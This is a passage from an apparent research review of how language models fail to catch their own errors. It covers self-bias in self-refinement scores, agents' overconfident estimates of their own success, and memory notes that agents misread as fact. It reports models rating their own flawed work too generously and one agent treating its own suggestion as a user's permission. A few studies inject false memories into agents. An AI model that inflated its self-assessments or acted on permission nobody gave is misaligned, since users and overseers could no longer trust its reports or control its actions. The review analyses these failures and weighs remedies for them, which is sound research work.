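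Tsui also took errors that small models had made themselves and showed them to the same models in the user's turn. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Leaving out the hardest competition problems raised the rate slightly, to between 10.5% and 12.5% on one of the two sources. Tsui treats the overall range as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Even this range may include some errors that the models would have avoided on any second attempt, without seeing the earlier answer.

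So if such a model makes 100 mistakes, changing who appears to have made them would fix roughly 4 to 11. The simplest explanation for the other 89 to 96 is that the model can't find the mistake, whoever appears to have made it. The blind spot has a large effect on errors that a model can recognise, but the model can't recognise most of the errors it actually makes.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They multiply together matrices that describe how a small change in the network's activations at one step affects the next. If the spectral radius $\rho$ of the product (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is at least 1, an error grows as the model writes, and they claim that the blind spot appears exactly then. A word such as "Wait" is supposed to restore correction if the relative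 size of the change it causes, $\kappa$, exceeds a threshold:

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

This threshold is zero or negative when $\rho$ is at least 1, so whenever the theory predicts a blind spot, it also predicts that any word will remove it. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold "vacuous" in that range. To match Tsui's result for "Wait", they use $\rho = 0.95$, where their theory predicts no blind spot. In their proof, they also derive the condition with the opposite inequality and then reverse it.

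The theory also treats an external error as fixed text and an internal one as a disturbance in the activations, but in Tsui's benchmark both are inserted text. The reported data are also inconsistent. The main results give an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models before any remedy, but the separate figures for the four text models average about 36%. The paper adds nothing reliable to Tsui's training-data explanation.

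### Scores that rise faster than quality

Self-refinement loops often use the model's own score to decide whether a revision is better. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2024) compares these scores with outside measures of quality over ten rounds of revision. It defines self-bias as the model's average score for its own output minus the true score. Translations are scored from 0 (perfect) down to -25, losing one point for each minor error and five for each major one.

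One Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 translated it as a statement about four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored the translation -11. After two revisions, the translation was still about four rats that had developed diabetes. The human rater scored it -11 again, but GPT-4 gave its own translation a perfect score of 0.

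A graduate student rated 50 translations by each of three models before the first revision and after the tenth. Average self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5, while quality did not measurably improve. Xu and colleagues conclude that refinement amplifies the bias. The trend was the same by automatic measures in other translations and in maths problems.

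The loop kept a revision only if the model's own score went up, which could by itself produce much of this growth, because selecting for high scores also selects for scores that are too high. Suppose the original translation and its ten revisions are all equally good, but the model's scores for them vary at random with a standard deviation of 4 points. Keeping the version with the highest score then raises the score by about 6.3 points on average. GPT-4's self-bias rose by 6.5, which could therefore have happened without the model favoring its own translations more.

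Another of their experiments supports this interpretation. Three open models each wrote several separate translations of a sentence, with no revision, and picked the one they scored highest. Llama 2 7B's self-bias was 8.8 points with one candidate and 20.9 with 32. In the refinement loop, the model was given only the latest text or feedback, so the growth in self-bias there can't come from reading a long record of its own approval.

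Selection can't explain the bias that existed before the first revision. That bias might reflect poor knowledge of Yoruba, since a model that misunderstands the source text will overlook its own mistranslation. It might also reflect a preference for familiar wording. GPT-4 and Gemini scored another system's translations too harshly, but they scored their own paraphrases of those translations more generously relative to quality. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to paraphrases that were worse than the original translations but that the models rated as better.

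All three models improved over successive revisions when they were given better feedback. Xu and colleagues used a separate evaluation model that had access to a correct translation, and gave the models only the location, type and severity of each error. The score for GPT-4's sentence about the mice rose from -11 to -1 in two rounds. GPT-4 could evidently repair the translation but couldn't find the errors on its own.

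### Reflection in reasoning models

Reasoning models check their work without being asked, and often go on writing after they reach an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight such models. The researchers used another language model to mark each possible final answer in a solution, and called the text between one answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged or ended with another right answer. Usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

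These percentages make the problem look worse than it is, because most first answers were right and didn't need changing. Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 problems right at first and checks each answer once. If it keeps all the right answers and corrects 3 of the 15 wrong ones, 97% of its checks confirm the first answer, even though it has fixed a fifth of its errors.

The researchers' attempt to save computation gives a similar figure for a real model. Qwen3-8B averaged 84.7% accuracy when it reasoned to the end and 80.9% when they stopped it after its first answer. The extra checking therefore corrected about a fifth of the answers it would otherwise have got wrong.

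This seems to conflict with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have little or no blind spot. The same Qwen3-14B model, for example, recovered from 11.7% of inserted errors with its reasoning mode off and 84.3% with it on. The kind of error can explain the different results. Many inserted errors are obvious to a model that checks its work, while the errors in its own first answer are ones it already missed while reasoning.

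Kang and colleagues also found that, in two pairs of open models, reinforcement learning (training that rewards right final answers) raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 and 4.6 points but the contribution of later reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. They then trained two smaller models on solutions with different shares of successful corrections, from none to all. The chance that a wrong answer would become right at the next attempt stayed between 3.6% and 5.9% whatever the share.

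### Committing before the reasoning

A model may also settle on an answer before it has written anything to re-read. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning off at eleven evenly spaced points, from start to end. At each point they asked several times for an immediate answer and recorded how often it matched the model's final answer. They called the confidence progressive if the match rate climbed steadily, and premature if the rate was already high at the start or did not clearly rise.

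Premature confidence went with worse reasoning. On common-sense questions, a separate model found 0.47 logical flaws per response when confidence was premature and 0.17 when it was progressive. On three harder tests, responses with premature confidence had only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many flaws as those with progressive confidence. These counts depend on the checking model's judgement. In one of the paper's examples, the answering model had to choose which ideas a man would dislike. Its reasoning was that he would like one option, and it chose another. The checking model called this a contradiction, although the two are consistent.

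An early match can also mean that the model knows the answer. Larger models showed more premature confidence even before reinforcement learning, as expected if they could answer more questions without reasoning. Still, when a model is committed from the start, rereading its own answer can't have caused the commitment. This limits what hiding a first answer can achieve, because such a model will immediately commit to the same option again.

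Gai and colleagues used the same measurements to change the training. During training, they checked the model's early answers at six points in each response and compared them with the correct answer instead of the model's final one. They multiplied the match rates by weights running from 0.5 at the start to -0.5 at the end, then added the results to get a penalty. A response with a match rate of 1 throughout gets a penalty of zero, while one whose match rate rises evenly from 0 to 1 gets -0.7, which works as a bonus.

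On a hard arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose from 19.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 61.1% with Gai and colleagues' method. Some of this gain came from rewarding partial progress in failed attempts. When they applied the new reward only to successful attempts, accuracy still rose by 24 points. Gains elsewhere were smaller, such as 5.8 points for Qwen3-8B on science questions. The method improves how a model reaches its answer, but they did not test whether it makes the model better at correcting an answer it has already given.

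Training has made models much more likely to check their work, and reasoning models recover from most errors that an experimenter inserts. There is much weaker evidence that training has made models better at finding their own errors. That evidence comes mainly from open models from 2025 with at most 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't settle how well the strongest models of late 2026 correct themselves.

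### Missing knowledge or inflated confidence?

To separate these explanations, Ni compared Qwen3.5-27B's second attempts when its first answer was visible and when it was hidden. When the model received no hint about the right answer, about 79 of every 100 errors remained with its earlier work hidden, and another 13 remained when that work was visible.

Bias towards the model's own answer isn't needed to explain the 79 errors. The model may well be overconfident about them, but this would come from a false belief or faulty method that it applies each time it answers the question. The visible text must have had some effect on the other 13, either by making the model more confident or by leading it through the same written reasoning to the same conclusion.

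In the other experiments, models' abandoning right answers on request is evidence against stubborn confidence, and a habit of ending a turn once it contains an answer would be enough to explain the blind spot. The scores that Xu and colleagues collected, however, were demonstrably too high. To show that the model overrated the translations because they were its own, a study would have to find that it scored equally poor translations by another system less generously. Roytburg and colleagues made this kind of comparison with wrong answers.

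## Conversations and agents that re-read their earlier output

Most of the experiments so far involved one answer and one follow-up. In a long conversation or an agent's task, the input may contain dozens of the model's earlier replies, and the model builds on them as well as judging them. A wrong earlier answer can therefore cause later errors without making the model overconfident. Suppose an agent is 60% sure of a figure and then takes three further steps, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the figure is wrong, the result will be wrong too, even if the later steps are right (a carried-over error). An agent that put its chance of success at 51% (0.6 × 0.95³) would still be well calibrated. It would be overconfident only if it reported more, such as the 86% it would get by treating the figure as certain.

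That mistake is easy to make, because a transcript usually contains the figure but not the 60%. An agent that made this mistake would resemble Stocker and Simoncelli's self-consistent observer, which treats an uncertain judgement as settled. But most studies of long conversations record only whether later answers are right, so they can detect carried-over errors but not inflated confidence.

### Replaying a conversation without the model's replies

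To measure the effect of a model's earlier replies, researchers replay a recorded conversation with the user's messages intact and the model's replies deleted or replaced with neutral text. They then compare the model's new response with one it gives when it sees the full history. This method is limited because users wrote their messages in reaction to the replies that are now missing. For example, "The second one is not working" makes no sense without the list of references that came before it.

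Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replayed 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges with four models, the strongest of which was GPT-5.2, and used GPT-5 to compare the responses. When a one-sentence summary replaced each earlier reply, three of the four models responded about as well as they did with the full history. When the placeholder "[Response provided]" replaced each reply instead, only one model did. All four responded clearly worse when the user's earlier messages were deleted too. The models needed so little history partly because 36.4% of the later user messages were self-contained requests.

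The replies in this experiment came from the chatbots in the original conversations, so the models were mostly reading text they hadn't written. When the researchers gave each model its own replies instead, the placeholder often did about as well as the full history.

One of their examples shows how an old reply can cause a new error. A user asked for code based on UMAP, a method for drawing complex data in two dimensions, and three turns later asked for a similar method, t-SNE, instead. When the model could see the UMAP code, it copied a setting from it, the Jaccard distance measure, into the t-SNE code and introduced a bug. Without the earlier reply, it wrote correct code. Nothing in this example suggests that the model had become more confident in the UMAP code.

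Huang and colleagues call such cases context pollution. A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, flagged 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 responses (14.3%) as polluted. The researchers took the 96 cases in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and generated new responses. The judge flagged none of them. The researchers conclude that the content of the replies causes the problem, not the length of the history. But finding no pollution was almost guaranteed, because a response can't repeat a false fact from an earlier reply that is no longer there. The researchers also didn't generate new responses with the original history, which would have shown how many cases disappear by chance.

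In one of these tests, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text in its "earlier replies". The text was random filler, but the model accepted it as its own because it appeared in the assistant's turn. Models in the experiments on ownership bias seem to accept inserted answers for the same reason.

Since old replies help in some turns and not in others, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide when to drop them. For each turn, it estimates the probability that the judge would prefer the response written with the full history. The system then subtracts a penalty that grows with the length of the old replies, and keeps them only if the result exceeds a threshold. This preserved more than 99% of the performance of always keeping the replies with 87% of the tokens, but it doesn't show that dropping replies makes responses better.

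### A small average effect made of large opposite ones

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tasks with objective scores. It had 627 instructions of six kinds, such as maths problems, programming tasks and requests to call software functions. A simulated user revealed each instruction piece by piece over several turns. All five models scored lower this way than when they received the whole instruction at once, by 0.137 to 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1.

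The researchers then replayed the conversations with the word "Acknowledged" in place of every reply before the last. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, so the models' own replies explain only a small part of the loss. To check whether the shorter input caused the rise, they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In the 264 conversations where they compared the two versions, the short replacements raised scores by 0.069 and the long ones by 0.068. This is a better control for length than the one in the pollution experiment, because it scores the final answer instead of looking for traces of text that has been removed.

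The average combines gains and losses. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on function calls and lowered them by 0.133 on programming, perhaps because a draft program is useful to build on. It also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average by 0.149. On pass-or-fail tasks, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The success rate rose from 69% to 75%, while 26% of the outcomes changed. Some would have changed in any rerun. When the researchers repeated 60 of their most effective edits to single replies, 17 gave a different kind of result in at least one of three runs.

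Those edits came from a further experiment that replaced one reply at a time. Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than with the complete instruction, and found at least one helpful edit in 63.7% of them. That figure is hard to interpret because, on pass-or-fail tasks, they chose only failures, so a rerun could only match or improve the result. Each conversation also had about six reruns. If each rerun had a 10% chance of success regardless of the edit, 47% of the failed conversations would have had at least one success. The actual share was 48.4%. The figures for whole conversations don't have this problem, because they include conversations that originally succeeded.

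*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) found a larger loss on 48 maths problems that arrived in four to nine pieces. The models saw either the whole conversation or only the user's messages, with no placeholder for the missing replies. Keeping the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's final success rate from 0.896 to 0.688 and Mistral-7B's from 0.354 to 0.063. Llama-4 Scout's fell from 0.958 to 0.854, but that drop was not statistically significant. Across the three models, there were 34 cases where a model solved a problem only when it couldn't see its earlier replies, and 5 where it did so only when it could. Şenol didn't control for length, but length is unlikely to be the main cause, given Li and colleagues' results.

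Mistral-7B's errors are a good reason not to interpret such losses as overconfidence. Each reply had to end with either a final answer or a statement that the model needed more information. When Mistral-7B could see its own replies, it tended to keep asking for more information at the last turn, even though it had everything it needed. It had made the same request after each earlier piece of information and continued the pattern. This behaviour suggests too little confidence, if it reflects confidence at all. Huang and colleagues describe the opposite error in other conversations, where models invented a missing detail early on and then used it for several turns. Both errors lower accuracy, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which one occurred.

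### Errors that make further errors likelier

A model's mistakes can also affect steps that don't depend on them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between -99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

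Sinha and colleagues scored only the latest update. If the correct total is 40, the total in the history is 50, and the next word is worth 7, then 57 counts as right. A model that trusted its wrong total completely could still get a perfect score. Yet accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose, so too much trust in earlier answers can't explain the drop. They suggest that the model treats its history much as it treats worked examples in a prompt, and continues in the same style, including the mistakes. They call this self-conditioning.

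Small losses of accuracy matter in long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects itself, it has an even chance of completing $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps without a mistake. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 34 at 98%.

Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which kept nearly perfect accuracy over 100 turns with a correct history, got worse as the researchers added errors to it. Asking models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing older turns reduced it. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected even when every earlier total was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. This result fits the evidence that reasoning models recover from most errors an experimenter inserts, and it suggests that self-conditioning is a smaller problem for current agents than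 for the models of 2024.

Şenol's second experiment shows how accumulated errors can look like confidence. Three models without extended reasoning tracked a budget, a stock of goods or something similar over 100 turns, answering a question at each turn. Their accuracy averaged roughly 0.6 over turns 1 to 5 but about 0.1 from turn 21 onwards. When a program replaced the transcript with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy in turns 21 to 100 averaged between 0.65 and 0.71. The summary removed the model's replies, shortened the input and supplied the right figures at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the replies.

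Şenol also drew three answers from GPT-4o-mini at every turn. From the start of the conversations to the end, accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, but agreement between the three answers fell only from 0.79 to 0.64. Some systems use agreement between samples as a measure of confidence, and by that measure the model's overconfidence would have grown from 18 percentage points to 56. Carried-over errors can produce this result even if the model doesn't favour figures it wrote itself, because all three answers start from the same wrong figures in the transcript.

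### Confidence over several turns

Of these works, only *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) set out to test whether a model's stated confidence changes as it builds on its own replies. Three models each answered a question and then responded to four neutral requests, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" As a control, each model answered the same question five times in separate conversations.

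Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.029), whereas Harshavardhan had predicted that confidence would rise. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.007 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.001, but neither change was significant. Claude's fall would no longer be significant after a standard correction for testing three models.

The experiment used only 15 questions per model, five each of factual, technical and open-ended. Nearly all of Claude's drop in confidence came from the open-ended questions, where it fell by 0.094. On the factual and technical questions, all three models started out about 98% to 100% confident, so their confidence could hardly rise. Claude's result is therefore weak evidence that confidence falls, and the experiment as a whole is even weaker evidence that it doesn't rise.

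It is also unclear when the models stated their confidence. The score compares the first turn with the fifth, but the paper describes only one request that mentions confidence, and it appeared once per question, at a random position.

The calibration results are even less reliable. Harshavardhan reports that Gemini's ECE stayed near 0.33 from the first turn to the last when it could see its earlier replies, but fell from 0.327 to 0.005 in the separate conversations, and concludes that seeing its own replies prevented a natural improvement. But a model can't learn anything from one separate conversation to the next. Gemini's confidence hardly changed across these conversations, so the scoring of its answers must have changed. The most likely cause is that the study marked answers to the open-ended questions as right or wrong, even though those questions were designed to have no single correct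 answer.

In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B became much more overconfident at the second turn, after the user tried to talk it out of its answers to trivia questions. Its ECE rose from 0.064 to 0.264. The model changed many more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so much of the excess confidence at the second turn was in answers it had just adopted under pressure, not in its original ones.

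### Agents' estimates of their own success

Researchers can also track confidence over time by asking an agent, at any point in a task, how likely it is to succeed. A change in the estimate may well be rational, since an agent that has just found the faulty line of code has more information than it did before. The estimates are therefore informative only when compared with how often the agent succeeds.

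In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected estimates for 100 difficult programming tasks. The table gives the average estimate before the attempt, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and after the agent finished its patch.

| Model | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
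| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

All three models were far too confident in the finished patches, but they had been at least about as overconfident before any patch existed, so seeing the result can't be the main cause of the overconfidence. Their confidence estimates fell during the work, but by about the same amount for attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed, so the drop was little help in telling them apart. The estimates rose sharply again at the end, which may be due to the prompts. Reviewers in the middle of a task had to look for signs of confusion in a record of the work, while those at the end saw only a tidy patch.

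For one task in a web browser project, the estimated chance of success was 45% before the attempt, because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. The estimate rose to 82% afterwards because the patch looked sound, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution draws attention away from what makes a task hard. Estimates made before attempts separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64 against 0.51 to 0.58, but the differences were not significant.

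These reviewers were separate agents running on the same model, and the patch was not part of their own conversation. The experiment therefore shows that agents can be very overconfident about work that nothing marks as theirs. In a small comparison on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini both rated GPT's patches as more likely to succeed than Gemini's. GPT put the chances at 74% and 51%, and Gemini put them at 91% and 72%. GPT solved more of the tasks, so both models may have been responding to better work, and GPT's ratings are not clear evidence of self-preference.

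Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, addressed the question more directly by having agents estimate their own chance of success as they worked. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted 500 programming tasks and gave an estimate after every tool call, with their work so far in view. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. In four of the ten models, the final estimates separated successes from failures significantly better than the first estimates did.

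The agents that judged their own ongoing work often grew more confident, while the separate reviewers grew less confident. This would fit with models being more lenient towards work in their own turn, as in the code review experiments. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models, tasks and prompts. A proper test would give the model the same half-finished transcript twice, once as its own work and once as another agent's.

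A record of failure can make some models more cautious. In another experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models received nine offers of programming work, each earning them a dollar if they succeeded and costing them a dollar if they failed. The models had a 50% chance of being able to solve each task, and their answers and results from accepted offers stayed in view. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the offers, but its estimates of its chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. Every model was still overconfident at the end, putting its chance of success above 50%.

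### Notes that an agent later reads as fact

An agent that works for days or weeks can't keep everything in its context window, so many agents save notes and load them later. A note can leave out details from the transcript, such as who made a claim and whether anyone confirmed it.

In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with an assistant's own suggestions. In one scenario, the assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without asking, and the user either agrees or changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it only if the user agreed. Across four models and four memory systems, agents acted correctly in both versions of a scenario at most 23% of the time. With the complete conversations instead of notes, they did so only 3% to 14% of the time, so poor note-taking does not fully explain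 the failures. Labeling each suggestion as accepted or not accepted by the user raised the score from 9% to 34% for a Qwen model and from 7% to 41% for a DeepSeek model. The agent's error is to treat its own idea as an instruction from the user, which is a mistake about permission rather than probability.

Agents also save general rules that they infer from past tasks, and a bad rule can return after it is deleted. If the agent followed the rule before the deletion, the record of that task contains the mistaken action, and the agent can infer the same rule from it again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They compared agents that kept only records of past tasks with agents that kept both records and rules. Across three models and three sets of tasks, adding the rules lowered the success rate in seven of nine cases. For Llama-4 Scout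 on simulated science tasks, it fell from 20.0% to 7.2%, below the 9.4% of an agent with no memory. A design that worked out new guidance for each task and then discarded it beat the records alone in all nine cases. That design also learned which kind of guidance to use, which may account for part of the gain.

Relying on a note can be reasonable. In *MemDoctor* (2026), putting false values into an agent's memory raised its failure rate by 43 points, and the agent cited the false record in 97% of its wrong answers. But the failure rate rose by 68 points when the agent had no other evidence and by only 10 when other notes or saved images still supported the right answer. If the agent had trusted its memory too much, the other evidence should have made less difference. It seems to have used the false record mostly because it had no better evidence.

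An agent sometimes follows a false note in its memory even when it recognises the correct answer. In a case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory wrongly linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. The agent recognised that the correct answer to a new problem was 61, but still doubled it to 122. The paper attributes this to a belief that the memory induced, but an agent that has just identified the right answer may instead be following the note as an instruction. In another of the paper's cases, the agent was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. This single illustration is the only observation of confidence in these works on memory.

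Memory could inflate confidence most directly if an agent saved the same claim several times. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) warns that systems with several agents may store a claim as established because it appears repeatedly, even when the agents copied it from one another or made the same mistake in response to the same prompt. A model would double count evidence in the same way if it treated its own earlier answer as independent support, but the error is harder to notice with saved notes because they may not show that they share a source.

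## Trials of ways to separate answering from checking

If seeing its own answer makes a model too lenient, hiding the answer or who wrote it during the check should help, so trials of these remedies are also evidence about the cause. Moving the answer to the user's turn, adding "Wait" and dropping old replies are small edits to what the model reads. The remedies below change how the work is organised, so their results are harder to interpret. For example, starting a new conversation removes the sign that the model wrote the answer, the reasoning behind it and perhaps tens of thousands of tokens of other text, and any of these changes could explain an improvement.

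### Reviewing in a fresh session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the simplest way to separate answering from checking, which is to paste finished work into a new session and ask for a review there. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artefacts (Python functions, technical documents and presentation scripts), and Song used the same model to insert five errors into each, 150 in all. The model then reviewed every artefact three times under each of four conditions.

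The main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of reported problems that match an inserted error) with recall (the share of inserted errors that the review finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A reviewer can't get a high F1 by reporting everything, which ruins precision, or by reporting only the most obvious error, which ruins recall. All figures in the table are percentages.

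| Review | What the reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in runs 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Artefact only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 37.2, 25.0, 23.7 |
| Same session, one review | Full history | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 | 25.7, 28.6, excluded |
| Fresh session with the original prompt | Prompt and artefact | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 | 23.8, 20.8, 26.9 |
| Same session, second review | Full history and first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 | 18.7, 22.5, 23.9 |

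In the first version of the paper, posted in March 2026, Song reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, but had tested only the first run for significance. In the revised version, which averages over runs, only the lead over a second same-session review is statistically significant (p = 0.004 after correction for three comparisons). The lead over the reviewer with the original prompt is just short of significance (p = 0.057), and the lead over a single same-session review is well short of it (p = 0.26).

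Song excluded the third run of the single same-session review because 92% of its reported problems appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song kept no raw model output, so nobody can confirm that the model wrote them. With that run included, all three differences would be significant.

Even the remaining difference is hard to attribute to the session. The same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English. The scoring program compared keywords with descriptions in Korean, so the fresh reviewers may have lost some credit. The second same-session reviewer could also see the first review, and if it left out problems already listed there, that alone would lower its score. The trial also had no condition in which a fresh review followed a same-session one, so it doesn't directly test where a second review should take place.

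Another weakness is that the errors were inserted rather than made during the production session, so the history contained no reasoning that would make them look right. The scoring also counted only inserted errors as real, so a reviewer would have lowered its precision by reporting a genuine mistake Claude had made while writing. The code-patch experiment by Khullar and colleagues avoids both problems.

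### Answering check questions with the draft hidden

A method from 2023 hides the draft for only part of the check. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues proposed it in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). It has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims in it.
3. It answers those questions.
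4. It writes a final answer based on the draft and the results.

In one example, a chatbot included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly said Chicago.

The researchers used Llama 65B to compare three ways of doing the third step. In the joint version, the model wrote and answered the questions in one prompt, with the draft in view. In the two-step version, it answered them in a second prompt that contained only the questions. In the factored version, it answered each question in its own prompt.

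| Task and measure | No check | Joint, draft visible | Two-step, draft hidden | Factored, draft hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People by profession and birthplace, precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Wikipedia category lists, precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Short factual questions, F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 |
| Biographies, factual score out of 100 | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 |

Hiding the draft helped on every task. On the first task, the two-step version gave 0.68 wrong names per question, compared with 0.98 for the joint version, and almost as many right ones (0.38 compared with 0.41). Checking as a whole was less selective and removed about a third of the right names, since the model gave 2.95 wrong names and 0.59 right ones without it.

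Dhuliawala and colleagues say that hiding the draft helps because a model that can see a false statement tends to repeat it. Their model, Llama 65B, had no chat training, so the result doesn't depend on the draft being in an assistant turn. The result shows that a visible draft can make checking less reliable, but they didn't measure whether it also changes the model's confidence.

On biographies, the largest gain came when the model, after answering the questions separately, compared each answer with the draft and marked the inconsistencies. This raised the score from 63.7 to 71.4. The model had the draft in context for this step, so the draft needs to be hidden only while the model gathers evidence. On the category lists, open questions gave a precision of 0.22, against 0.19 for yes-or-no questions that contained the claim, probably because the yes-or-no questions put part of the draft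 back in context. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) builds the same separation into training examples, where the model answers a check question without its first answer in context.

### Debate without names

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, used copies of the same model, and each copy read its own previous answer and one from a peer. The standard prompt labelled which answer was the model's own and which was the peer's. The anonymised prompt removed these labels and put the answers in random order.

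When the two answers differed on medical questions, the Qwen2.5-32B agent with labels adopted its peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time, a gap of 60.8 percentage points. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%, a gap of 2.4 points.

The authorship labels had a large effect, but in the opposite direction from choice-supportive bias. They made the agent defer to its peer, and removing them made it keep its own answer more than twice as often. The labels shifted the agent towards its peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test. The only sizeable exception was Mistral-7B on maths problems, which kept its own answer 53.5% of the time with labels and 45.9% without.

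A gap near zero is also almost guaranteed without labels. Both answers come from copies of one model and appear in random order, so the agent cannot favour its own on average. Even a strong preference for familiar wording would leave the gap near zero, because both answers would be equally familiar.

Anonymising made models more selective about changing their answers in some cases. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of abandoning a right answer for a peer's wrong one fell by 64.3%, while its rate of correcting a wrong answer fell by only 14.9%. But debate accuracy stayed largely the same across the models and tests that Choi and colleagues compared.

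### Several answers from the same model

Kadavath and colleagues showed a model several of its own answers instead of hiding its answer. They sampled five answers to a question, listed them as "brainstormed ideas" and then asked the model whether a particular one was true. If the question was who the third US president was, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model might be asked whether Monroe is correct.

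This improved the models' judgements on short-answer tasks and helped less with long answers such as programs. The list adds no historical evidence, but it shows the model how uncertain it was, which a single sampled answer can't show.

Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because a model with a false belief will repeat it. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, this happened with both DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. For two of Claude's eight wrong answers, all three further attempts repeated the original error. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.790 for Claude. The confidence the models stated along with their answers did much better, at 0.956 and 0.937, and averaging the two measures did not reliably help.

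These figures are imprecise because there were so few errors, and three attempts can produce only four levels of agreement, which limits the AUROC. More attempts would give a finer score, but agreement would still be high when the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer.

### Checking by another model

A different model should be less likely to make the same error as the model that answered. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine sets of problems. The checking model was given a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about them and judged whether the answer was correct. They measured the benefit as "verifier gain", the accuracy of the answers the checker accepted minus the accuracy of all answers.

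Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right, and a checker accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 74 accepted answers, 73% are right, a gain of 13 points. If the checker instead accepts 32 of the wrong answers, the gain falls to 3 points, even though it still accepts 54 right answers.

Gains were smallest when a model checked itself, slightly larger when it checked another model from its family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. Models that solved more problems also accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family. Models accepted more of each other's errors when their solutions were more alike.

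Factors other than self-preference could also explain this. A strong model has few errors to remove when it checks its own answers, but more when it checks answers from other families, because most of those models are weaker. Some models had also done much of the checking already. Qwen3 models checked their work in 96% of their original answers and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

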